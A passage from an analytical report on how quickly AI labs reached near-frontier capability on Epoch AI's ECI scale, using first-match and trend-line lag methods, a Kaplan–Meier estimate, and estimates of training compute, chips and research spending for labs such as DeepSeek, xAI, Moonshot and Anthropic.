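Thinking Machines is harder to judge. It is genuinely interested in customisation, since it was selling Tinker before it had a model of its own. The right test would be to tune Inkling and its rivals on the same company's data and compare the results. A weaker model that is easier to tune might do better. But general ability still matters, because the lab's customers can also download models from DeepSeek or Moonshot. Thinking Machines evidently knows this, since it mentioned the Artificial Analysis score before customisation when it announced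 Inkling 2 Small.

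## Time to near-frontier on common capability scales

The date a lab got near the frontier often depends on whether it is judged by Arena ranks, Artificial Analysis scores or the company's own benchmarks. Epoch AI has scored most of the important models on one scale, the ECI, and using its scores changes several of these dates. By the start of September 2026, only three of the ten startups had released a model that qualifies as near-frontier: DeepSeek after 17 months, xAI after 23 and Moonshot after 40. Zhipu's GLM-5 missed by four points, though it had looked likely to qualify.

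### How the ECI combines benchmarks

The ECI formula predicts a model's benchmark score, p, from its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D, and slope, α. Turned round, it gives the capability that a score implies:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. If a model scored 60% on both, its implied ECI would be 150.5 from WeirdML and 147.3 from ARC-AGI. The ARC-AGI result should count for more because ARC-AGI scores change faster with capability, which makes the estimate more precise. If the two tests were equally noisy, the best combined estimate would weight each result by the square of its slope, giving about 147.7.

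Epoch AI requires a model to have at least four benchmark scores between 10% and 90% to get an Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) score, because scores near 0% or 100% provide little information about capability.

A single capability score is a fair summary only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and they mostly do. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, with 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different ones. There is also some support for converting points into months, because *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that capability rose roughly linearly over time, even though its method used no dates.

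### Two ways to count months behind

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and it has an ECI of 157.3 in Epoch AI's data from 1 September. There are two reasonable ways to calculate how far behind the frontier it was.

One way to measure K3's lag is to find the first leading model that scored at least as high as K3. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex fell just short in February 2026, with 156.2, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March. By this method, K3 was 4.4 months behind.

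The other is to use the leaders' trend line, which reached 157.3 around 10 February, 5.1 months before K3's launch. The same answer comes from dividing the gap in points by the speed of the frontier. The line stood at 163.4 on K3's launch day and was rising by 1.18 points a month:

months behind = (163.4 − 157.3) / 1.18 ≈ 5.1

K3's 90% ECI interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which translates into anything from 3 to 7 months behind.

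scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, made both calculations soon after the launch, with a preliminary ECI of 155.5. The first-match method gave 4.4 months then too, because K3 still fell between the same two OpenAI models. The trend line gave 6.1 months, just outside the near-frontier limit. Both are backward-looking gaps. scaling01 also estimated a forward-looking gap, the time a follower will need to reach the best model available now. That came to about 8.6 months for Moonshot to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The forward gap is longer if the follower improves more slowly than the leaders did.

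| Model | Launch | ECI | Months behind, first match | Months behind, trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 127.5 | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 139.1 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 146.9 | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | 6.7 | 6.3 |
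| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 146.2 | 9.9 | 9.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | 4.6 | 7.3 |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | 152.6 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | 4.4 | 5.1 |

The methods disagree most about Mistral Large 2 because the record score hardly rose for a year after GPT-4. The first model to match Large 2's score was an April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo, released only three and a half months before Large 2, but the trend line had passed that score in November 2023.

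First-match gaps also depend on when record-setting models happen to be released. GLM-5.1 scored half a point more than GPT-5 Pro, so its first match is the next record-holder, Gemini 3 Pro, which is two points stronger and came out six weeks later. If GLM-5.1 had scored slightly lower, its gap would have been six months instead of 4.6. The trend line avoids such jumps, and scaling01 prefers it for similar reasons. It is the better basis for the near-frontier test, although it can hide a real pause in progress like the one after GPT-4.

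An early-2026 calculation measured labs against a single trend line for the whole period since April 2024. By that measure, xAI's lag ranged from 1.0 to 11.5 months, DeepSeek's from 1.8 to 11.9, and Mistral's from 4.6 to 17.8. But the calculation's worked example doesn't match its own calibration. The example dates an ECI score of 137.5 to February 2025, whereas counting back from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025 at the stated 15 points a year gives October 2024.

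With Epoch's September data and launch dates, the smallest gaps are 1.7 months for xAI, 2.2 for DeepSeek and nearly 8 for Mistral. Mistral's figure changes so much because it depends on how fast the frontier was advancing in mid-2024. A one-point gap equals less than a month at 15 points a year, but almost two months at the earlier pace of 6 points a year.

### How long each lab took

The table counts unfinished cases up to 1 September 2026, when Epoch's data end, so it leaves out stronger models that several labs have released since then.

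| Lab | Start or restart date | First near-frontier model | Months taken | First leading-group model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Startups** | | | | |
| DeepSeek | July 2023 | V3 | 17 | R1, 18 months |
| xAI | March 2023 (announced July) | Grok-3 | 23 | Grok 4, 28 months at the latest |
| Moonshot | March 2023 | Kimi K3 | 40 | K2 Thinking, 32 months |
| Mistral | April 2023 (announced June) | none | more than 41 | none |
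| MiniMax | January 2022 | none | more than 56 | none |
| Reflection | March 2024 | none | more than 30 | none |
| Safe Superintelligence | June 2024 | none | more than 27 | none |
| Thinking Machines | February 2025 | none | more than 19 | none |
| Inflection | March 2022 | none | stopped at 24 | none |
| 01.AI | March 2023 | none confirmed | stopped at 22 | none |
| **Restarts** | | | | |
| Meta | June 2025 | Muse Spark | 10 | Muse Spark, 10 months |
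| Zhipu | March 2023 | none | more than 42 | GLM-5, 35 months (probable) |
| Microsoft | March 2024 | none | more than 30 | none |
| Xiaomi | April 2025 | none confirmed | more than 17 | none |

xAI's result is the most secure. Grok-3 beat its threshold by almost seven points, and even the bottom of its interval is well above the line. DeepSeek's V3 passed by about two points, but its interval extends below the line. R1 passed by eight points a month later, so DeepSeek took 17 or 18 months either way.

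Moonshot's date is much less certain. K2 Thinking scored about a third of a point below the near-frontier threshold at 32 months, and K3 scored one point above it at 40 months. Moonshot's earlier k1.5 may have reached the threshold at 22 months, but it has no ECI score. Meta's Muse Spark passed by an even smaller margin than K3.

Zhipu's case changes the most. GLM-5 needed about 150.2 to count as near-frontier but scored 146.2, and the upper end of its interval was 147.9. GLM-4.5, the other candidate, has no score, but GLM-4.6, released two months later, scored 141.3, below the 142.7 that GLM-4.5 needed. MiniMax's M2 probably fell short too, since it needed about 146.1 in October 2025 and M2.5, released in February 2026, scored only 146.8.

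There is also less reason to think Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro has reached the line since September. The argument relied on an average lag of four months for the best open-weight models in 2026, a figure that probably comes from matching individual releases. Epoch AI also puts that average gap at 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the trend line's pace, so an open-weight model with an average gap could fail the near-frontier test.

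Moonshot and probably Zhipu reached the top five of the Artificial Analysis index first, although that was supposed to be the harder goal. The two indices measure different things. scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index in July, and argued that it measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. On that index, K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind when measured by matching releases, and 2.9 months behind when measured by trend line.

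### Three, six or twelve months behind

The choice of a six-month limit matters a great deal. These are the months each lab took to release its first scored model within each limit:

| Lab | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 18 (R1) | 17 (V3) | 10 (V2) |
| xAI | 28 (Grok 4) | 23 (Grok-3) | 21 or less (Grok-2) |
| Mistral | none | none | 15 (Large 2) |
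| Thinking Machines | none | none | 17 (Inkling-Small) |
| Moonshot | none | 40 (K3) | 28 or less (K2) |
| MiniMax | none | none | 49 or less (M2.5) |
| Meta, from restart | none | 10 (Muse Spark) | 10 (Muse Spark) |
| Zhipu, from restart | none | none | 30 or less (GLM-4.6) |

Some of the twelve-month figures are upper limits because earlier models have no scores. Epoch's entry for Grok-2, for example, is for a December 2024 update, released four months after the original.

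DeepSeek is the fastest startup under every limit, but Mistral's position depends on which limit is used. With a twelve-month limit, Mistral comes second among the startups, probably ahead of xAI, but with a six-month limit it has not yet built a near-frontier model.

A twelve-month limit also favors recent entrants, because a year's progress now amounts to more than twice as many points as in early 2024. Inkling-Small met the limit in July 2026 despite being more than 13 points below the leaders' line. Inkling, released the same month, narrowly missed it at 12.4 months behind.

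A six-month cutoff is especially awkward for Chinese labs. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Under an eight-month cutoff, Moonshot would qualify at 28 months with K2, Zhipu would qualify with GLM-5.1 at 37 months after its restart, and Mistral would qualify at 15 months. It is more accurate to describe Moonshot and Zhipu as seven months behind for most of 2026 than to call one a success and the other a failure.

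### Counting the labs that haven't finished

The three startups that reached near-frontier capability took 17, 23 and 40 months, a median of 23. This median is a poor guide for a new lab because it excludes seven others that hadn't reached that level when observation ended.

The Kaplan–Meier estimate, which medical researchers use for patients who leave a trial early, makes use of the unfinished cases. Each lab counts as "at risk" of reaching the frontier for as long as it has been under observation. Whenever a lab succeeds, the estimate uses only the labs still at risk:

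S(t) = product of (1 − d / n) over every month up to t in which a lab succeeded

S(t) is the share of labs still without a near-frontier model after t months, d is the number that built one in a given month, and n is the number still being tracked that had not built one just before that month.

| Month | Event | Labs at risk | Share still without a near-frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | DeepSeek succeeds | 10 | 9/10 = 90% |
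| 19, 22 | Thinking Machines and 01.AI leave the count | | 90% |
| 23 | xAI succeeds | 7 | 90% × 6/7 = 77% |
| 24, 27, 30 | Inflection, Safe Superintelligence and Reflection leave | | 77% |
| 40 | Moonshot succeeds | 3 | 77% × 2/3 = 51% |
| 41, 56 | Mistral and MiniMax leave | | 51% |

The median time is the month in which S(t) falls to 50%, but S(t) stays above 50% throughout. An estimated 49% of startups reach near-frontier within 40 months, so the median is more than 40 months, or more than 56 if the last part of the curve is taken literally. S(t) also stays above 50% when the four restarts are included.

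These numbers are very rough. A standard 95% interval for the 49% runs from about 16% to 92%. Moonshot's success alone cut the estimated share of labs not yet near the frontier from 77% to 51%, because only three labs were still in the calculation by then. Its K3 model passed the threshold by a single point.

The result also depends on how one measures months behind the frontier. With the first-match method, Mistral succeeds at 15 months, DeepSeek at 17, xAI at 21 and Moonshot at 34. The Kaplan–Meier median is then 34 months, while the median of the successes alone is 19. Under both methods, counting only the successes makes entry seem much faster than it is.

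The estimate may still be too optimistic. It assumes that labs that leave the count would have done about as well as those that stay. That is reasonable for Thinking Machines, which is young, but not for Inflection and 01.AI, which gave up. If those two count as labs that will never succeed, the share that builds a near-frontier model within 40 months drops from 49% to 37%.

The sample is also too small to show whether newer labs are slower. Two of the five startups founded in 2023 succeeded within 23 months. Reflection and Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, have both passed that age without succeeding. But if each had the same 40% chance of succeeding by then, both would fail more than a third of the time.

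### A faster frontier

Newer labs will probably take longer because the frontier sped up in September 2024, from about 6 ECI points a year to 14. When xAI registered in March 2023, the leaders' line was at about 123. Grok-3 came out 23 months later and needed 132 to qualify as near-frontier, or 9 points more. When Thinking Machines started in February 2025, the line was at 143. A model it launches after the same 23 months, in January 2027, will need about 163, or 20 points more.

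That comparison probably overstates the extra difficulty. Newer labs can buy better chips and copy published designs, so each point may take them less effort. But the same delay now leaves a lab more than twice as many points behind.

DeepSeek and xAI also released their models before the threshold rose to reflect the first reasoning models. On 12 March 2025 it jumped from under 133 to over 137. V3 would have missed the threshold if DeepSeek had released it after that date. R1 would still have passed until mid-May and Grok-3 until late April, so the lower threshold made passing easier for those two, but they didn't need it to pass.

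The date of the acceleration is uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated that progress sped up from 8 to 15 points a year in April 2024. Its 90% range was March 2023 to August 2024 for the date and 1.3 to 3.1 times for the size of the speed-up. If the acceleration began in the spring of 2024, Mistral Large 2 was fewer months behind than the later trend lines imply.

Frontier progress may have sped up again. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 when Anthropic released it on 9 November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The September trend line, extended to that date, gives 168, which puts Fable 5.2 about five months ahead of the trend. One model isn't enough to establish a faster trend, and 174 is at the top of the range Epoch expected for the next record. But a few more results like it would raise the near-frontier threshold for every lab still trying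 to reach it.

### Tuned models, revised scores and specialists

A lab can raise a model's ECI score by training for the benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges this and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do it more aggressively, which would make their gap to the frontier look smaller than it is. Epoch AI tries to limit selective reporting by running many tests itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards, but this doesn't help if a model was trained on material that resembles the questions.

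The bias doesn't seem to have been large for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The April preview has an ECI of 149.2, which puts it about nine months behind the trend line, close to the eight months that CAISI's partly private tests implied. The bias could matter more for K3, which passed by only one point. The open-weight gap also widened when Artificial Analysis switched to mostly private tests, though the mix of skills tested changed too.

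Score revisions are another problem. K3 gained almost two points between July and September as new results came in. GPT-6 Astra's score was 166 in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and 169 by November. In between, Epoch changed its statistical method, mainly to get better-justified error ranges (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). Bogaart and colleagues report that the change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. A revision of that size matters little for ranking models, but it could reverse the results for K2 Thinking, Muse Spark and K3.

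A perfect score would imply infinite capability, so Epoch's new method treats 100% as 99.9%. On ARC-AGI alone, 99.9% implies an ECI of 178, while 99% implies 167. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, objects that this choice affects the index. The effect should be largest for the strongest models, which set the frontier that other models are compared with.

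A general score can hide a model's strength in one area. Lee found that Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. K3, by contrast, was stronger in programming than in mathematics. scaling01 ranked it with the best models at writing fast chip programs, but it trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. A lab that only wanted to sell a programming tool might reasonably say that Moonshot got near the frontier earlier than the ECI suggests.

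In computer security, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. That lag is shorter than the trend-line method gives for any of Zhipu's 2026 models on the general index, but still just outside the six-month limit.

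## Training compute and computing budgets compared

DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok-3 came out four weeks apart in early 2025, and their ECI scores are less than a point apart. If Epoch AI's estimates are right, Grok-3 used more than a hundred times as much training compute. Compute clearly matters, but the size of the final training run can't fully explain why some labs got near the frontier sooner than others.

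Discussions of compute often mix up three quantities. Final training compute is the number of operations, measured in FLOP, in the run that produced a released model. A lab's chip capacity is the hardware it can use at a given time, for any purpose. Its yearly compute bill covers experiments, final training runs and answering customers' requests.

A lab's computing budget can grow even when its newest model uses less training compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* concludes that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than the older GPT-4.5. Yet OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

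### How to estimate a training run

If a lab publishes a model's size and the amount of data it learned from, anyone can estimate the pretraining compute:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, only the parameters used for that token count.

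Thinking Machines' Inkling has 41 billion active parameters, and the lab pretrained it on 45 trillion tokens:

6 × (41 × 10^9) × (45 × 10^12) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert such figures into money:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations a second. At 25% utilisation, meaning the run achieves a quarter of that speed, Inkling's pretraining would take about 12 million H100-hours and cost $25 million at $2 an hour. Denain and Wu allow for utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the cost between $13 million and $62 million.

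The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which is harder to estimate because outsiders rarely know how many answers the model generated. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimated the compute used for this stage of R1's training. It assumed 8,000 training steps, each with 1,024 questions, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. At 8 operations per token for each of 37 billion active parameters, the total came to about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or around $1 million. Epoch took the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that they might be wrong. DeepSeek later reported a cost of $294,000, so the estimate was more than three times too high, even though DeepSeek publishes far more detail than most labs.

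When a lab doesn't reveal a model's size, an analyst can estimate its training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the length of the run and a guess at utilisation. If the hardware is secret too, the last resort is to estimate compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI does this by comparing the model's scores with those of models whose compute is known. When it tested the method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. The method tends to overestimate the compute used by labs that train unusually efficiently.

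### Estimates for each lab

The table lists each lab's first near-frontier model, or its strongest candidate if it has none. If that model has no estimate, a second row lists another model from the same lab that has one. "Derived" figures follow from published details of the model or hardware. "Guessed" figures depend mainly on benchmark scores, prices or loose remarks by the company.

| Lab | Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Status |
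|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3, December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | derived |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | 4 × 10^24 | derived, reinforcement learning guessed |
| xAI | Grok-3, February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | derived |
| xAI | Grok 4, July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | guessed |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3, July 2026 | no estimate | |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2, July 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | derived |
| Mistral | Large 2, July 2024 | 2.1 × 10^25 | guessed |
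| Thinking Machines | Inkling, July 2026 | 1.1 × 10^25 | derived, pretraining only |
| Reflection | Beam, October 2026 | about 10^25 | derived, pretraining only |
| Inflection | Inflection-2.5, March 2024 | 1.0 × 10^25 | guessed |
| 01.AI | Yi-Lightning, October 2024 | just under 10^25 | derived, method not stated |
| MiniMax | M2, October 2025 | no estimate | |
| Safe Superintelligence | none released | no estimate | |
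| Meta | Muse Spark, April 2026 | no estimate | |
| Zhipu | GLM-5, February 2026 | no estimate | |
| Zhipu | GLM-4, January 2024 | 1.2 × 10^25 | derived |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-V2.6-Pro, autumn 2026 | no estimate | |
| Xiaomi | MiMo-7B, April 2025 | 1.1 × 10^24 | derived |
| Microsoft | MAI-1-preview, August 2025 | no estimate | |

The figures for K2, Inkling and MiMo-7B come from applying the rule to the model sizes and token counts the labs published. Beam's figure is based on Reflection's account of using 6,144 GB300 chips for just under four weeks. It assumes each chip is 2.5 times as fast as an H100 and runs at a quarter of its top speed. The other figures come from Epoch.

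None of the figures in the table is a total that the lab disclosed for that model. Inflection came closest, publishing a figure of 10^25 FLOP for Inflection-2 and then saying that Inflection-2.5 had used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, that would be 8.4 × 10^24. Epoch rounded this up because Inflection-2.5 was better than Inflection-2 and seemed unlikely to have used less compute.

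Grok-3 is the clear outlier. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) names it as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. Epoch rates its estimate for Grok-3 as high-precision, but the estimate relies partly on statements by xAI and Musk about hardware and training time. At 40% utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about four and a half months to do the estimated 4.6 × 10^26 operations. There was just enough time for this between the start of Colossus in September 2024 and Grok-3's launch in February 2025, but only if all the chips had power from the beginning, which reporters doubted. If half of them ran for three months, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^26, though the second 100,000 chips may have made up some of the difference. Even the lower figure is nearly forty times R1's.

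The estimate for Grok 4 is even weaker. Epoch AI calls Grok 4's training run the largest known, but describes the xAI statements behind the estimate as often vague. Palazzolo reports in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning* that, according to xAI, Grok 4 used ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning as Grok-3. The two models' estimated totals differ by only about a tenth, well within the estimates' margin of error.

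Among the labs with compute estimates, the first two to get near the frontier were xAI, which used the most compute, and DeepSeek, which used some of the least. Mistral Large 2 used about five times as much compute as DeepSeek's R1 and came out six months earlier, but it was nearly eight months behind the leaders' trend. Inkling used almost three times as much as R1 and was still more than six months behind, even though better training methods should have let the same compute produce a much better model by July 2026 than in January 2025.

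R1 also shows how little compute it took at that point to improve a model through reasoning training. It scores 6.6 ECI points higher than V3, the model DeepSeek built it from, and took at most a fifth more compute, probably much less if DeepSeek's own cost figure is right. xAI used most of Grok-3's compute to train a larger base model, which Epoch AI thinks was probably inefficient for its size.

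### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's technical report for V3 puts total training at 2.788 million H800-hours. Pretraining took 2.664 million, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. DeepSeek priced each hour at $2, for a total of $5.576 million. When R1 came out a few weeks later, many people treated that as the cost of building a rival to OpenAI's best model, and others accused DeepSeek of making the number up.

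DeepSeek's reported training hours for V3 are believable. Epoch AI checked them against the model's design and called the accusation of hidden chips implausible. DeepSeek said that its cluster of 2,048 H800s took 3.7 days to process each trillion tokens, or about 180,000 chip-hours. V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining should have taken about 2.66 million chip-hours, which matches DeepSeek's reported total. The 6 × parameters × tokens rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which the chips could complete in the reported time at only about 23% utilisation. If DeepSeek had left extra chips out of its total, the implied utilisation would more likely have been suspiciously high.

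Epoch found it harder to explain why V3's training had been so expensive. The likely reason is communication between chips. V3 sends each token to eight experts in each of 58 layers, and most of those experts are on other chips. Epoch calculated that just delivering the data to the experts could take 11 days if all of it went over the slower network between servers. Returning the results and adjusting the parameters would bring the total to several times that, possibly more than the whole 55-day run. DeepSeek avoided most of the delay by sending data while the chips were calculating and by keeping much of the traffic on the faster links inside each server.

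Sceptics also pointed out that V3 was much better than Meta's Llama 3 70B, which had used about twice as much compute. Epoch attributes this to V3's better design, and perhaps better data.

The $5.6 million excludes failed experiments, earlier models, salaries and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek acknowledges in its technical report that the figure leaves out earlier research and experiments. The $2 an hour is a notional rent, since DeepSeek used its own cluster. If each H800 cost $30,000, the 2,048 chips would have cost about $61 million, before servers and networking.

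Outside estimates of the full cost are much higher and much less certain. Second Thoughts' *China's DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* cites an analysis by the researcher Nathan Lambert that put V3's full cost far above $5.5 million. TBPN Digest's *DeepSeek's real cost and the new AI reasoning paradigm, explained* (2025), a summary of a technology talk show, gives $500 million to $1 billion for the company's infrastructure. That range is plausible for a fund that, according to SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates*, kept adding to its stock of GPUs. But it would cover hardware bought over several years, some of it for trading, and DeepSeek can use the same chips for many models. It therefore makes little sense to divide that total by V3's cost or to treat the two figures as competing estimates of the same thing.

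V3's $5.6 million should be compared with the rental value of another lab's final run. By Denain and Wu's method, Inkling's pretraining would have cost about four or five times as much as V3's.

### Chips in use at the leading labs

A company can own chips it doesn't use for frontier AI, or use chips it doesn't own. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) counts what each lab uses for research, training and serving customers, in H100-equivalents. These are its estimates for December 2025:

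| Lab | Chips in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is one of the better supported because the company has published the electrical capacity of its data centres: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converted this into chips using the power needs of Nvidia's servers. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold over those two years, from 103,000 H100-equivalents. It grew faster than the electrical capacity because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch also estimated the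 total from OpenAI's reported $16 billion cloud bill and got a broadly similar result.

The computing power of Google's and Meta's AI labs is harder to estimate because the labs share hardware with the rest of each company. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, but it needed some of them to choose posts and advertisements for its users. Even with a wide margin of error, Meta's new AI division probably had hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents six months after the restart, and perhaps as many as Anthropic. That makes its quick return to the top five much less surprising.

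Epoch's data don't cover Mistral or any Chinese lab. Smaller labs have described far smaller clusters. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, each about as fast as an H100. Mistral's 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips amount to fewer than 10,000 H100-equivalents, and the 10,500 chips that Reflection used for Beam's reinforcement learning amount to about 26,000. These figures may understate total capacity because they don't necessarily include all of a lab's chips. Still, Anthropic used more than 40 times as many chips as Reflection had for its largest known run.

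SpaceXAI is last in the table despite building one of the world's best-known clusters. Colossus 1, which it now rents to Anthropic, makes up about 300,000 of the 615,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's estimate. xAI had enough chips for the largest known training run, but OpenAI had almost three times as many by late 2025, which let it do more research and serve more customers at the same time.

### How much goes to experiments

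Two of the Chinese labs had to disclose their spending when they listed in Hong Kong. Denain and Wu took the compute costs from the listing documents and estimated how much of that money went into the models the companies released. They assumed that labs pay for a model about three months before releasing it, so they matched each spending period with releases one quarter later.

| Company | Spending period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
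|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Zhipu | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

OpenAI spent 23 times as much as Zhipu on research compute, but each spent only about a tenth of its total on final training runs. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models that were never released. A new lab that budgets only for its flagship model's final training run is therefore likely to run out of money long before it has worked out what to train.

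A large part of MiniMax's training compute went into Hailuo, its family of video models. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although that is a lower bound because the total still includes video research. MiniMax's higher share might mean that it needed fewer experiments because it could see what had worked elsewhere, but Zhipu was also following the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's.

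These are shares of spending, and the shares of computation could be different. Chips often sit idle between experiments or while engineers fix failed jobs, so a dollar spent on research probably buys fewer operations than a dollar spent on a final run. Zhipu's total also covers only fees for outside computing services, not the hardware it owns, so its real research budget was somewhat larger and the share for final runs may have been smaller.

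The same shares allow a rough estimate for DeepSeek. By its own figures, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million to train. If that was between 9.6% and 22.6% of its spending on research compute, the total was about $26 million to $61 million. This is only a guess, since DeepSeek released other models during that period and may run fewer experiments than its rivals. It suggests that developing V3 cost many times the published training figure, but far less than $1 billion a year.

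The gap has widened since. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times what it spent in 2025. Anthropic spent just over 40% as much as OpenAI in 2025, which implies between $6 billion and $7 billion. Anthropic's spending then reportedly doubled from about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $6 billion in the second. These totals include the cost of serving customers, so they aren't directly comparable with the research figures in the table. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025.

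### Anthropic's correction

Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), an article published on 4 December by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on X. He confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong.

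If that is right, the usual extrapolation greatly overestimates Claude's training compute. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 in March 2023 would have reached about 4 × 10^27 by June 2026, some forty times Anthropic's ceiling.

Kaplan knows the real numbers, and outsiders don't, but he was also arguing in his article that training compute is a poor measure of a model's capability. Still, Anthropic probably wasn't trying to escape regulation. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) notes that laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and that Anthropic has been calling since June for 10^25, which would cover more of its own models.

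The statement covers only "most" models, so Anthropic's largest ones, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong commenter, had guessed about 3 × 10^26 for the Claude Opus 4 series and cut his estimate to roughly a quarter of that in response. He still thinks Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10^26.

It also doesn't directly refute Epoch's estimate of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4, because that model came out in 2025. Epoch called the figure speculative and gave a range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. But if most of Anthropic's stronger 2026 models used less than 10^26, Opus 4's true figure was probably towards the lower end of that range.

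Anthropic's own data help explain why outsiders overestimate training compute. According to 机器之心, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Most of that gain must have come from post-training, so anyone who assumed the higher scores required more pretraining would have overestimated the later models' compute. For this reason, Epoch avoids estimating reasoning models' compute from their scores, but few other kinds of evidence exist for closed models.

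The estimates for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Thinking Machines are largely safe from this error because the labs published their models' sizes and token counts. The estimate for Mistral Large 2 is more vulnerable because it relies partly on benchmarks. The estimate for Grok-3 is based on xAI's hardware, so we can't infer from Anthropic's correction whether it is too high.

A lower estimate of Claude's training compute makes the final run look more affordable for new labs. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $225 million, which Reflection and Safe Superintelligence could each have paid from the money they have raised. Inkling's pretraining took about a ninth of that compute, yet Inkling scored far below Claude models that used less than 10^26 FLOP on the Artificial Analysis index.

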